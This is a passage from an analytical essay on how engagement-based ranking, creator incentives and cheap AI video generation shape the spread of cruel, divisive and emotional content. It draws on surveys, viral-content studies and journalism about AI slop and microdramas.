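A click on a headline shows what makes someone curious, but researchers have to ask people whether they are glad to have seen something. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each person both sets mixed together in random order and asked about each tweet's tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

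The tweets chosen by engagement were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied in the chronological feed. They were also sadder (0.22), more anxious (0.23) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Since the chronological feed also came from accounts people had chosen to follow, those choices alone can't explain the extra anger.

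People's opinions of the two feeds differed much less. Overall they liked the engagement feed slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The popular idea that engagement ranking gives people things they don't want therefore held here only for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to how much they liked the political tweets. A developer who trained a model on such signals would introduce the same error.

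The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less hostile than the engagement feed, but the hostility fell mainly because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If the same is true of cruelty in video, choosing videos by what viewers say they want would reduce the suffering of characters they sympathize with, but not the humiliation of villains.

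The study covered one site at one time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. Past recommendations had also influenced whom they followed, so the algorithm affected even the chronological feed. If users had already learned to write angrier posts because angry posts got more attention, those posts would appear in both feeds, and comparing the feeds would not measure that change.

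### Awe, anger and the decision to share

Positive material can also attract attention. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2011) recorded all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page over three months in 2008, about 20% of which reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. They measured positivity by counting words, and had people rate 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they evoked. They also accounted for how long each article was displayed prominently, since editors can make an article popular by putting it at the top of the page.

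More positive articles were more likely to reach the list. Each standard deviation increase in awe, which readers might feel at a medical breakthrough, raised an article's chances by 30%, almost as much as anger, at 34%. Practical usefulness raised the chances as much as awe did, while sadness reduced them by 16%.

Berger and Milkman explain this pattern by arousal, meaning how physically stirred up a person feels. Awe, anger and anxiety make people want to act, for example by emailing an article, whereas sadness makes them passive. The researchers tested this idea in small experiments. In one, 45 people read a story about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Those who read an infuriating version rated their likelihood of sharing it at 5.71 out of 7, compared with 3.37 for a milder version, and felt more stirred up. In another, participants rated their likelihood of sharing a story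 about an advertising campaign at 3.97 for a funny version and 2.92 for a less funny one. These participants only said what they would do, but the results agree with what *Times* readers did.

The three studies do not support a single rule about negative emotion. The first two columns give the change for a one-standard-deviation increase in an emotion. The third gives the difference in how readers felt after reading tweets from the engagement feed.

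| Emotion | Clicks on headlines (Robertson and colleagues) | Chance of reaching the most-emailed list (Berger and Milkman) | Readers' feelings, in standard deviations (Milli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | No clear effect | +34% | +0.27 |
| Fear or anxiety | −0.7% | +21% | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.7% | −16% | +0.09 |
| Joy or positivity | −0.9% | +13% | +0.12 |
| Awe | Not measured | +30% | Not measured |

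Fear, sadness and joy have opposite signs in the first two columns. Robertson and colleagues suggest this is because people click in private but share in front of others. Someone may be curious about a sad story but not want to be the one who sends it to friends. Differences between the two websites and in how emotion was measured could also be responsible.

If the reason is privacy, the effect of engagement ranking depends heavily on the kind of engagement it uses. A recommender that weighted shares heavily, as Facebook's did in 2018, would favour outrage and awe over grief. One that relied on clicks or views would promote the story of the abandoned kitten more. Changing the signal can have a large effect. When YouTube added watch time to its recommender in 2012, views immediately fell by 20% because misleading thumbnails no longer helped videos as much.

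### From text to video

These experiments are all entirely or mostly about text. Upworthy tested teaser pictures as well as headlines, but Robertson and colleagues could not study the pictures because the archive did not include them. The *Times* articles were written journalism. The Twitter users saw tweets as they normally appear, some with photos or video, but the researchers did not analyse the videos separately.

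Upworthy readers saw a headline and decided whether to click, while people using a short video feed that plays automatically see the first seconds of a video before deciding whether to leave. This difference could matter because a headline can make people curious about something awful without showing it, but a video has to show it at some point. Viewers may be quicker to leave when they see suffering than when they read about it, or they may find it harder to look away. The experiments with text can't show which reaction is more common.

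The evidence on video is thinner and suggests the opposite. YouTube's watch-time result counts against lurid videos, and in the hand-labelled Elsagate sample the disturbing videos tended to have fewer views than suitable ones. Neither is a controlled experiment on cruelty, and none of the text studies measured cruelty either. An angry tweet about taxes, for example, is negative but doesn't involve anyone's suffering. Berger and Milkman tested disgust, which is closer to gore, and found no significant effect, but *Times* articles rarely evoke disgust.

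Emotional videos probably get more attention than flat ones. It is not yet clear whether cruel videos do better than videos that stir other strong emotions, and the answer may differ between toddlers, teenagers and retired people on Facebook.

### Why producers combine quality with cheap tricks

Producers respond to whatever a platform rewards, so a full account has to include their choices. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, built a mathematical model in which creators compete for recommendations and each decides on two things. They can improve quality, $q$, which costs effort and which users like. They can also add gaming tricks, $g$, such as offensive language or a misleading thumbnail, which are cheap and which users dislike. Both raise engagement. In the simplest version,

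$$\text{engagement}=q+g,\qquad \text{cost}=q+\gamma g,\qquad \text{user's benefit}=q-\frac{g}{t}+\alpha.$$

Here $\gamma$ is below 1 because tricks take less effort than quality, $t$ is the user's tolerance for tricks, and $\alpha$ is what the user gets from an item made with no effort. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among those that leave the user no worse off than doing something else. Winning the recommendation is worth 1 to the creator.

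Suppose $t=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, and a creator needs an engagement score of 2 to win. There are several ways to reach it:

| Strategy | Quality | Tricks | Cost to creator | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A mixture | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Tricks only | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 |

Creators combine tricks with just enough quality to keep the user from leaving, because quality alone costs more than the recommendation is worth and the user would leave if offered only cheap tricks. A creator who adds more tricks must also add more quality, so Immorlica and colleagues call the two complements rather than substitutes.

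The user in this example gets nothing out of the winning item. If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and the user would get the effortless item, worth 1. Engagement ranking can thus leave people worse off than no ranking at all. In the model, if tricks take more effort, the average quality of what people consume can fall, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them. Once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. This would fit YouTube's finding that watch time rose after it demoted tabloid-style videos, although the model does not show that this mechanism caused the increase.

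If cruelty is the trick, creators might add a decent plot or attractive animation to get viewers to tolerate it. Viewers with a higher tolerance would probably be shown cruelty without either. If tolerance rises from 1 to 5, a creator can use five times as many tricks before having to add any quality. If AI generation makes polished pictures almost free, producers can afford more polish, and viewers who enjoy it may put up with more cruelty.

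The evidence for the model is modest. Immorlica and colleagues tested its main prediction on survey data from Milli's Twitter research, using a tweet's anger as a measure of tricks and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was a weak 0.13 in the engagement feed and close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality. If people like tweets for their anger, the same correlation would appear even if the angry tweets were no better written.

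The model also assumes that people know what they will get from an item before they consume it and decline anything that would leave them worse off. A toddler watching Elsagate videos on autoplay is a clear exception, and an adult who is curious about something horrible may be another. A producer would not need to add any quality for such viewers. The model also excludes people who enjoy cruelty, for whom it would not make an item worse.

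### How fast a small advantage could grow

A producer who copies successful videos can turn a small difference in attention into a large change in what gets made. Suppose there are 1,000 videos, of which 10 are cruel. In the next round, producers make one copy of each ordinary video and, on average, 1.2 copies of each cruel one. That gives 990 ordinary videos and 12 cruel ones. The odds, meaning cruel videos divided by all others, have grown from 10/990 to 12/990, a factor of 1.2. If the share of cruel videos at the start is $p_0$ and the factor stays at $k$, then after $n$ rounds

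$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=k^n\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

With $k=1.2$, the share of cruel videos grows from 1% to about 49% after 25 rounds. If moderators remove a fifth of the cruel videos in every round before anyone can copy them, the factor becomes $1.2\times0.8=0.96$, and the share falls to about 0.4% after 25 rounds.

| Copying advantage | Removed each round | Net factor | Share after 25 rounds | Share after 50 rounds |
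|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | None | 1.2 | 49% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 10% | 1.08 | 6.5% | 32% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1.023 | None | 1.023 | 1.8% | 3.1% |

The share grows when the net factor is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. For a copying advantage of 1.2, the break-even point is a removal rate of one in six. Removing 10% therefore does not stop the rise, but it delays it considerably.

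The last row treats the effect of one negative word at Upworthy as if it were a copying advantage. A type of video with that advantage would take about 200 rounds to reach half of all videos, compared with 25 rounds for an advantage of 1.2. If a round takes a week, that is about four years instead of six months. Faster production shortens the rounds, so a producer with a video generator could finish 200 much sooner.

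When producers only partly follow view counts, a lead in views gives cruel videos a smaller lead in copying. Suppose producers base half of their new videos on what got views and choose the other half without looking at view counts. While cruel videos are rare, a 40% lead in views then gives a copying factor of $1+0.5\times0.4=1.2$. The factor falls if producers rely less on view counts or refuse to copy cruel videos.

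Copying only the winners can magnify a small advantage in clicks. An average Upworthy headline in the data was shown about 3,800 times. With so few viewers, a headline with a 2.3% higher click rate would beat an otherwise equal rival about 55% of the time. A producer who copied only winners would therefore copy it about 1.2 times as often as its rival, turning a 2.3% advantage in clicks into a 20% advantage in copying. Real headlines usually differ in other ways that would decide most tests, so 1.2 is close to the highest ratio that such a small effect could produce under these conditions.

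Audience boredom can stop the rise without any moderation. If the advantage of cruel videos is 1.2 when they are rare and shrinks steadily to nothing by the time they make up 10% of the total, their share will level off at 10%. If moderators also remove a tenth of them each round, it will level off at about 4.4%. The decline in Upworthy's click rates suggests that audiences tire of a successful formula. But producers may respond to boredom by making the next batch harsher, and a model with only two kinds of video cannot represent that.

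The same arithmetic applies to pity, awe or cuteness, and content that is copied faster can displace cruelty. If 1% of videos are cruel and copied at a factor of 1.2, and 1% are cute and copied at 1.3, the cruel share rises to about 12% after some 20 rounds, as both kinds displace ordinary videos. It then falls below 2% by round 50, when almost all the other videos are cute. An observer who stopped counting at round 20 would report a rapid drift toward cruelty and miss the later decline.

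A video can be both cute and cruel, though, like one in which a kitten's parents throw it out. Producers who copy it because viewers love kittens will copy the abandonment as well.

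## From AI images of suffering to cheap AI video, 2023 to 2025

The first AI slop to reach a mass audience on Facebook was still pictures. During 2023 and 2024, pages filled with images of injured children, strange versions of Jesus and improbable log cabins, and individual pictures got hundreds of thousands of likes. Video followed in 2025, after Google and OpenAI released generators that could add speech and fine detail. Several of the people behind these pages and clips have talked to reporters or taught their methods in public, so there is much better evidence about their motives than about those of the Elsagate producers.

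### Injured children, crab Jesus and log cabins

404 Media's *Do You Like These AI Images of Dying, Mutilated Children?* (spring 2024) describes pictures that Facebook had recommended to the publication's readers. One picture, which had 70,000 likes, showed a child with an amputated leg holding a misspelled sign that asked for birthday likes. Most of the comments on the older pictures were birthday wishes or celebratory emojis.

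These pictures count as cruelty because their only appeal is the child's suffering, yet the people who responded to them seem to have meant well. The request for a like may explain part of the pictures' success. Sadness made readers less likely to share articles in Berger and Milkman's study, but a sad viewer can easily like a picture with a birthday sign and feel that this helps. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the page owners seem to have noticed the effect, since many of their captions included requests for a blessing, a mark out of ten or a word of encouragement.

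Luck also mattered a great deal. Several pages posted versions of a picture of a drowning girl with a birthday cake. One version had 5,000 likes and another had 267,000. The pages may have had followings of different sizes, but the girl and the cake can't explain the fiftyfold difference, because both versions contained them. A producer who saw only the second version would have badly overestimated the demand for such pictures.

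The main study of these pages, *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024), examined 125 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. The median page had 81,000 followers. Houses or cabins were a theme on 43 pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. Some of the children were healthy and showing off a painting or a carving, so fewer than 28 pages may have specialized in suffering children.

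Pictures that evoked pity or religious devotion got at least as much engagement as horrifying ones. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, got 209,000 reactions, about three times as many as the birthday sign. The most popular picture that DiResta and Goldstein report showed a kitchen. It got 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023 and was among the most viewed posts on Facebook. However, they found the pages they studied by searching for repeated captions, following links between pages and watching their own feeds, so their counts don't show how common each theme was across Facebook.

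Pages also changed themes in batches. One might post a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then wood carvings. The selection loop would produce this pattern, but DiResta and Goldstein did not interview the pages' owners and could not tell whether view counts prompted the changes.

The owners could reach people who did not follow them. Posts from sources that a user had no connection to rose from 8% of views in Facebook's feed in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. When 404 Media opened a new account in 2024, the first picture it saw was an AI-generated image of a log cabin. Six of the first ten posts were AI spam, and one of the pictures showed a starving, mutilated child asking for birthday wishes. This was a single account, but it had no history from which Facebook could have inferred an interest in such pictures.

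Many viewers could not tell that the pictures were fake. According to 404 Media's *Has Facebook Stopped Trying?*, Meta said in 2024 that it had about 40,000 people working on safety and security, twice as many as in 2018, but most AI images on Facebook still carried no label.

Some of the audience was fake too. DiResta and Goldstein describe a page that somebody had taken from a touring band. It gained more than 300,000 followers within about a week of changing its name, before it had posted anything that could explain the rise. Willison (2024) quotes a moderator of a Facebook group that spots AI images, who thought most engagement on the viral pages was artificial. If so, the like counts above overstate how many people these pictures moved, whether they showed cabins or children.

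### The bonus payments

Many of the pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied earned money by linking, in the first comment, to an outside website full of advertisements. Facebook also paid some producers directly. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes a tutorial in which an Indian YouTuber scrolls through a page of emaciated people and disasters and explains, in Hindi, that "the Indian audience is very emotional". He advises his viewers to start a similar page and collect Facebook's performance bonus.

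He gives the rate as $100 for 1,000 likes and says that a picture with 700 likes must have earned $100, though at that rate it would have earned $70. Slashdot's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, which summarizes the investigation, says that actual rates varied, but that 404 Media confirmed people in countries like India could earn significant sums if they went viral consistently. The bonus was by invitation, and Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* explains that posting steadily was a way to get invited. Producers therefore posted dozens of pictures a day, sometimes across many accounts. Meta defended the programme, saying it was working as intended if the posts met its standards and the engagement was authentic.

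The same tutorial recommends a second page, which mostly shows houses shaped like roosters, giraffes and mushrooms. That page had 113,000 followers, and the page of starving people had 112,000. The comparison is imperfect because the second page also included pictures of poor children, but the YouTuber recommends both pages for the same reason. He tells viewers that stranger pictures get more engagement and that American viewers are worth more to advertisers.

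Producers switched topics as the returns changed. Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop* quotes Koebler as saying that Jesus, dream homes and birthdays were doing very well in August 2024, and that spammers later turned to inspirational stories about Elon Musk to reach Americans. In 2025 some of them turned to the Holocaust. The BBC traced many pictures of invented Auschwitz prisoners to a network of creators in Pakistan who worked together to earn money from Facebook. Some history pages posted more than 50 times a day. *Holocaust for sale*, by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, compared such posts with the records of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. One post described a woman born in Kraków in 1928 and killed in Auschwitz, but the records list only two women with her name, both born before 1910 in other towns.

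Martin Degeling, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, said in AFP's *Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* that producers have to "constantly switch topics" to keep getting emotional responses, and that the Holocaust was the latest topic. If he is right, the pages were rotating through subjects that stir strong emotions, and a count that began with the cabins and ended with Auschwitz would make one change of topic look like a drift toward cruelty.

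Meta told the BBC that the Holocaust pictures did not break its content rules. It removed the pages for impersonating other organizations and trading accounts, so a producer who did neither could have kept the pictures up and continued earning from them.

### Cartoon cats, glass bridges and kittens

In the spring of 2025, *WIRED* found a new group of YouTube channels that combined children's characters with gore. Android Authority's *Cats, Minions, and body horror* (2025) summarizes the investigation. One channel described itself as fun for kids, but its cheerful cartoon cats soon saw their parents shot dead. In other clips, nuclear waste dissolved Minions, the yellow helpers from the *Despicable Me* films, and turned them into worm-like monsters. As in Elsagate, the friendly character attracted the click and the gore came afterwards. Android Authority doesn't name the makers or their software,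 and describes the tools only as readily available. The clips had hundreds of thousands of views, but odd comments made people suspect bots.

YouTube could remove such channels, but replacing them took little work. TechIssuesToday reports that users complained about imitators after YouTube closed one AI cat channel with thousands of subscribers.

Most cat stories were gentler. User Mag's *Why are kids crying to AI-generated cat videos?* says that thousands of creators had begun posting them. One was Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, whom NPR interviewed for Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. Garilao designs the characters with ChatGPT and animates them with Kling, a Chinese video generator. In one typical clip, a kitten asks to swim in a pool of slime, and his muscular father turns out to be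 stuck in it. That clip had over two million views, and the channel had nearly 500 million in all. These videos contain some peril, but the father's suffering is not their appeal.

The glass-bridge videos depended on a much more violent event. In a version from July 2025, a woman falls and drops a rock on a glass footbridge crowded with tourists, and the bridge collapses. Schenk (2025), in *Fact Check*, traced the video to the Instagram account of a self-described "AI creator", who claimed a billion monthly views and offered lessons in making AI video. In the caption, the creator invited people to imagine being on the bridge and added that the video was a simulation made for entertainment.

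By the autumn there were dozens of variants. In *People Are Using Zuckerberg's AI to Post Videos of Senior Citizens Falling*, Wilkins attributes the trend to Meta's generator and describes a formula in which somebody, usually an elderly woman, breaks the bridge, people panic, and within seconds the clip ends in mass death or a sentimental rescue. In the best-known version, which the Daily Dot traced to a Facebook page on 25 August, a golden retriever pulls a drowning child from the river.

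That clip shows that a view count is a poor measure of the appeal of cruelty. The person who reposted it on X said that the Facebook version had 57,000 likes and 12,000 comments, and that most commenters praised the dog. The repost, which mocked both the clip and its audience, got over 32 million views. Viewers had apparently enjoyed the rescue on Facebook and the mockery on X, but a producer who looked only at the totals would conclude that they wanted to see bridges collapse.

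Wilkins also found that many glass-bridge clips got only a few comments and reactions, so judging the formula by its hits alone would greatly overstate its advantage. The formula was nonetheless still in use in June 2026, when Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) warned readers about AI clips of collapsing rooftop pools.

Clips that were merely strange could get even more views. 404 Media describes one in which a creature in a shopping mall turns into a spider and then into a monstrous giraffe. Its attraction was the transformation, and it had 362 million views, more than ten times as many as the mocking repost of the bridge.

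### Violence and humiliation in anti-migrant clips

*New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, October 2025) described a set of AI clips about migrants crossing to Britain in small boats, which together had almost 8.5 million views. Some showed soldiers attacking the boats or celebrated their sinking. Five carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, but in most cases the tool was unclear. Eleven of the accounts that posted the clips also sold cheap goods through TikTok's shop, where sellers can earn a commission of up to 20%. TikTok removed 23 videos and said that three of the accounts had made sales.

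The most popular clip, with nearly four million views, showed a white man with a megaphone insulting South Asian passengers about their body odour as they approached the shore. A clip of soldiers firing at a dinghy had almost half a million views. Humiliation is also cruel, but the less violent of these two clips had about eight times as many views.

404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes a similar pair from an account that used OpenAI's Sora to make scenes of American immigration arrests. A clip of officers leading Walmart workers to a bus had 16,600 likes and four million views. A clip of officers separating a screaming mother from her baby had 1,400 likes. The two pairs are weak evidence that viewers prefer milder cruelty, because reporters chose the examples and moderation or luck could explain the gaps. They at least count against the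 assumption that the harshest version is always the most popular.

The comments on the arrest clips were very different from the birthday wishes of 2024. Several commenters on the clip of the mother and baby wanted the officers to take the baby too. Asking such viewers what they wanted to see would not filter out the hostility, as with the political tweets that Milli and colleagues studied.

In one case, violence with little else to attract viewers drew a small audience. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* reports on a channel whose 27 Veo clips had about 175,000 views, an average of 6,500 each. YouTube removed the channel when the reporters asked for comment. The clips got past whatever limits Google had placed on its generator, but they drew a much smaller audience than Garilao's kittens.

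### What the clips earned and what they cost

Nearly all the figures for earnings come from the people who received the money or hoped to teach others how to earn it.

| Source of income | Reported amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram views | $100 to $120 per million | Influencers' statements to 404 Media |
| A kitten channel on YouTube | $9,000 in its best month | Garilao's statement to NPR |
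| A Facebook page with 300,000 followers and Western viewers | $1,000 a month | A Pakistani creator's estimate to the BBC |
| One Pakistan-based account that posted Holocaust pictures, across several programmes | $20,000 in total | Screenshots that the BBC could not verify |

Garilao spends one or two hours on each clip and makes one or two a day, so earnings in the best month came to roughly $75 to $300 an hour. That month's income also exceeded a year's pay in the sort of entry-level job Garilao expected after university. The Pakistani creator told the BBC that Western views were worth about eight times as much as Asian ones. These differences in pay explain why people in Lahore or Manila make videos for Britain and America, and why $1,000 a month is enough to keep them doing it.

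The Instagram rate comes from 404 Media's *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich by Exploiting Disasters*, which describes an account whose most popular posts from about 24 hours in January had some 94 million views. If Instagram paid the usual rate on all of them, the owner made between $9,400 and $11,300 in a day. At that rate, an ordinary clip with 10,000 views would have earned about a dollar.

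A dollar can still cover the computing for a generated video. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each video uses about 100 watt-hours of electricity, including its share of training, storage and idle machines. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs one cent, which about 90 Instagram views would earn back. Chips and subscription fees add to the cost, and producers discard many attempts, but the electricity for a hundred attempts would cost only a dollar. The producer's own time is the larger expense, and templates and automation reduce that too.

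Coignion and colleagues also estimated how many videos people generate. They recorded Sora's public feed for 54 days in early 2026, shortly before OpenAI closed the service, and found 3.3 million videos, a rate of 22 million a year. They estimated another 111 million a year from a public counter on HeyGen, a different video service. With the counts disclosed by six other providers, the total came to about 6.2 billion a year, including 3.8 billion from xAI's Grok Imagine. To allow for what they could not observe, the researchers set a range of 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos for 2026, or 17 to 26 million a day.

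The estimate counts all videos generated, including many that never leave the maker's account, and it doesn't sort them by content. Even if cruel videos were rare, reporters could keep finding shocking examples indefinitely. If only one video in 10,000 were cruel, people would still be generating at least 1,700 cruel videos every day.

### Staged rescues and victims who do not exist

Producers who wanted to show an animal in danger had to use a real one before they could generate such scenes. Webworm's *Facebook Has an Animal Torture Empire* (2024) describes hundreds of Facebook videos of monkeys in distress. In many, a man comes across a young monkey trapped in mud or in a container and takes several minutes to free it. The journalist realized that the man must have trapped the monkey himself. Like the glass-bridge clip with the dog, these videos offer a rescue, and the delay before the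 monkey is freed adds to their watch time.

Making videos of real animal cruelty involves a crime in many places. In 2023 the BBC exposed online groups whose members paid people in Indonesia and elsewhere to torture baby monkeys on film. The FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security later investigated about 20 people.

A producer with a video generator can make a rescue video without a monkey or an accomplice. Replacing staged rescues with generated ones would clearly be a gain, since sparing even a few animals would outweigh a lot of unpleasant fiction. The same is true of sparing children, such as those frightened on camera in the Toy Freaks videos.

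It is unclear whether generated animals do replace real ones. The main account that Webworm followed started posting AI pictures in 2023, many of them of cute animals in holes, and added its first monkey video on 28 December that year. The artificial animals may therefore have gathered an audience for the real ones. This is a single account, and generators at the time could not produce a convincing six-minute rescue, so producers might choose differently now. But people who commission torture because it is real are unlikely to accept a substitute, and realistic fakes could make it harder for investigators to find the videos with living victims.

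It is easier to establish that generated video removes restraints on cruelty. Someone staging an animal rescue has to obtain an animal, risk arrest and listen to the animal scream, and each of these limits how many videos people make and how cruel the videos are. Someone typing a description needs no animal and hears no screams, though some legal risk remains. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge Collapse Causes Public Panic* (2026) reports that Chinese police detained a man who had made a fake video of the bridge collapsing. However, they detained him for spreading false information that caused a panic, and a video of a cartoon cat being murdered would not give them that reason.

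Generated videos can also harm real people. The invented prisoners distressed Holocaust survivors, and the Auschwitz Memorial began receiving comments that dismissed its genuine photographs as AI. The anti-migrant clips encourage contempt for real migrants. On balance, generation is better for people who would otherwise have been filmed, but worse for anyone previously protected only by the difficulty of filming such videos.

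### How the makers chose their subjects

Some producers planned to use suffering or hostility, as the Indian tutorial shows. *Hate for profit* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, identified 128 Facebook pages and groups, run from Sri Lanka, that mostly posted anti-migrant material for British readers. The operator taught paying students that political subjects were the most likely to go viral quickly. According to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan 'Grifters' Pumping Out AI 'Energy Policy Rage Bait'* (2026), he said he targeted old people because "they are the ones who don't like immigrants". He claims to have earned $300,000 from his pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*.

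Even this decision was meant to attract an audience rather than advance a cause. Some of the Sri Lankan pages occasionally praised immigration. Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror (2026) reports that the BBC later found other anti-immigration accounts that had switched from subjects such as American politics to get more engagement.

People who copied existing posts could spread cruel content with almost no intent of their own. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) is about a man in Pakistan who earned around $1,500 a month from one anti-Muslim Facebook page while running other accounts devoted to the Quran. He told the reporters that his work was "copy-paste" and that his English was too poor to understand the posts. "I just knew that I was getting views," he said. The reporters doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues,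 and he had every reason to plead ignorance. But his method didn't require him to understand anything except the view count. Bridle had suspected something similar of the Elsagate workshops, but in this case a maker described it himself.

The subject can also come from software. In one tutorial the BBC found, a creator asked a chatbot for important historical events to post about, and its answers included the Holocaust. The Pakistani creator who estimated page earnings for the BBC made no such pictures himself, but he worked in the same groups as people who did. At first he did not know what the word "Holocaust" meant.

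Garilao, by contrast, told NPR that each plot was a random idea that seemed funny. The father's misfortunes are incidental to the joke, and Garilao did not describe testing whether worse ones got more views. Trends did influence the videos, though. Garilao credited the $9,000 month to characters borrowed from "Italian brainrot", a popular family of AI-generated memes that includes a shark in Nike sneakers and a ballerina with a coffee cup for a head.

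## Vertical microdramas and AI fruit dramas, 2021 to 2026

A clip of a collapsing glass bridge ends in seconds, and its maker then has to attract the viewer again. Microdramas avoid this problem by ending each episode on a cliffhanger. They are serials filmed vertically for phones, with episodes of one or two minutes. Chinese companies developed the form with human actors. In 2026, people began using AI video generators to copy its plots with strawberries, bananas and eggplants in the leading roles. They could skip much of the usual trial and error because the live-action companies had already learned which plots keep people watching.

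### How a microdrama makes money

Microdramas, called *duanju* in Chinese, became popular in China during the pandemic. CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, cites a 2025 report by the research firm Media Partners Asia that put microdrama revenue in China at $500 million in 2021 and $7 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure is about $8 for each of China's more than 830 million viewers. Microdramas earned another $1.4 billion outside China that year, led by the United States. The firm expected revenue to reach $16.2 billion in China and $9.5 billion elsewhere by 2030.

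The paying apps usually give away the first episodes and charge for the rest, through a subscription or a price for the whole series. Their main expense is finding viewers; Vivek Couto, who runs Media Partners Asia, describes production as cheap and distribution as costly. Apps advertise on social media with short clips from their series, and can test many at once to see which brings in paying viewers at the lowest cost. If a paying viewer spends $10 on average, the app will buy more of an advertisement that brings one in for $9 and drop one that needs $11. A modest difference in appeal can therefore decide whether a scene reaches a few thousand people or several million, and the writers of the next series can see which scenes reached the most people.

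The free episodes are another test of whether a series holds its viewers. If 90% of viewers continue from each episode to the next, about 35% are still watching after ten episodes, when the app starts charging. If 95% continue, about 60% are. That five-point increase at each cliffhanger brings over two thirds more viewers to the paywall, so writers have a strong reason to judge every minute by whether people stay for the next one.

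A film can spend twenty minutes making the audience care about its heroine, but a microdrama has to show who has wronged whom almost at once. Viewers understand a slap or a public insult in seconds, without any backstory. They understand a kiss just as quickly, or the discovery that the shabby husband is a billionaire. Selecting for what holds viewers' attention from minute to minute therefore favours events they understand instantly, whether or not those events involve humiliation.

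Payment may also affect which stories succeed. DataEye, a Chinese firm that tracks the drama market, compared two rankings for 钛媒体's *水果AI、海马孕夫、蟑螂人......猎奇AI剧，为何霸榜海外？* in July 2026. On 29 June, the three most popular dramas on TikTok, where viewers pay nothing, were all AI series without a human character. They were about a cheating mango, a pregnant male seahorse out for revenge, and a cockroach whose partner betrays her during pregnancy. The seahorse series had gained as many as 360 million views in one week. DataEye's own top 30 for drama apps abroad, where most viewers pay, had hardly included a nonhuman character in months, and a gangster story with two heroines ranked first.

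DataEye's explanation is that free platforms reward whatever catches the eye, while paying customers expect a plot and pictures worth the price. That is plausible, but customers can't pay for a cockroach drama if the apps won't carry one. The comparison also separates strange stories from conventional ones, rather than cruel stories from kind ones. A gangster series may well contain more suffering than a drama about a mango having an affair.

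### Humiliation, revenge and who wins

A *Beijing Evening News* (北京晚报) reporter watched more than a hundred Chinese fruit dramas for *雷人短剧披上水果外衣卷土重来* (2026) and found that they copied live-action microdramas almost completely, so their plots are a fair guide to both genres. More than 70% were stories of revenge and comeback. In the most common revenge plot, a man abandons a pregnant woman, the hospital asks whether to save the mother or the baby, and the villain finally gets a public "face-slapping", a Chinese expression for a humiliating comeuppance, with or without a real slap. The reporter didn't say how the dramas were chosen, so the 70% is best read as "most".

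Coercion also appears in the romances. In one standard formula, a domineering company boss, in this case a durian, tells the heroine that she now belongs to him and threatens anyone who touches her. The series presents this as devotion. In *She Ate the Cheater*, one of the hits that DataEye describes, a cockroach husband gives his wife medicine and calls her a stupid incubator. The title suggests that she eventually eats him.

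Many of these plots take the victim's side. In *Banana Woman's Revenge*, from the Beijing reporter's collection, the heroine sells her own peel to put her coconut boyfriend through school. He becomes successful and leaves her for a grape. She ends up on the street until a strawberry friend helps her, then returns in a solid gold peel as the richest heiress in the fruit world.

Some live-action microdramas on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, follow a similar pattern. *Narrative Techniques, Feminist Discourse, and Consumerist Incentives in Douyin Micro-Dramas* (Liao, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, opens with a viral example. A man explains in voiceover how he will trap his "semi-independent" girlfriend, and persuades her to sell her house. She then pours water over him and reveals that she knew about the plan. Liao argues that such dramas borrow feminist language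 to sell products, and that they make men look despicable and unnecessary. The thesis examines thirteen selected cases, including some that involve the stereotypes of the gold-digger and the hysterical woman. These cases show that plots rewarding the victim can go viral, but not how common such plots are.

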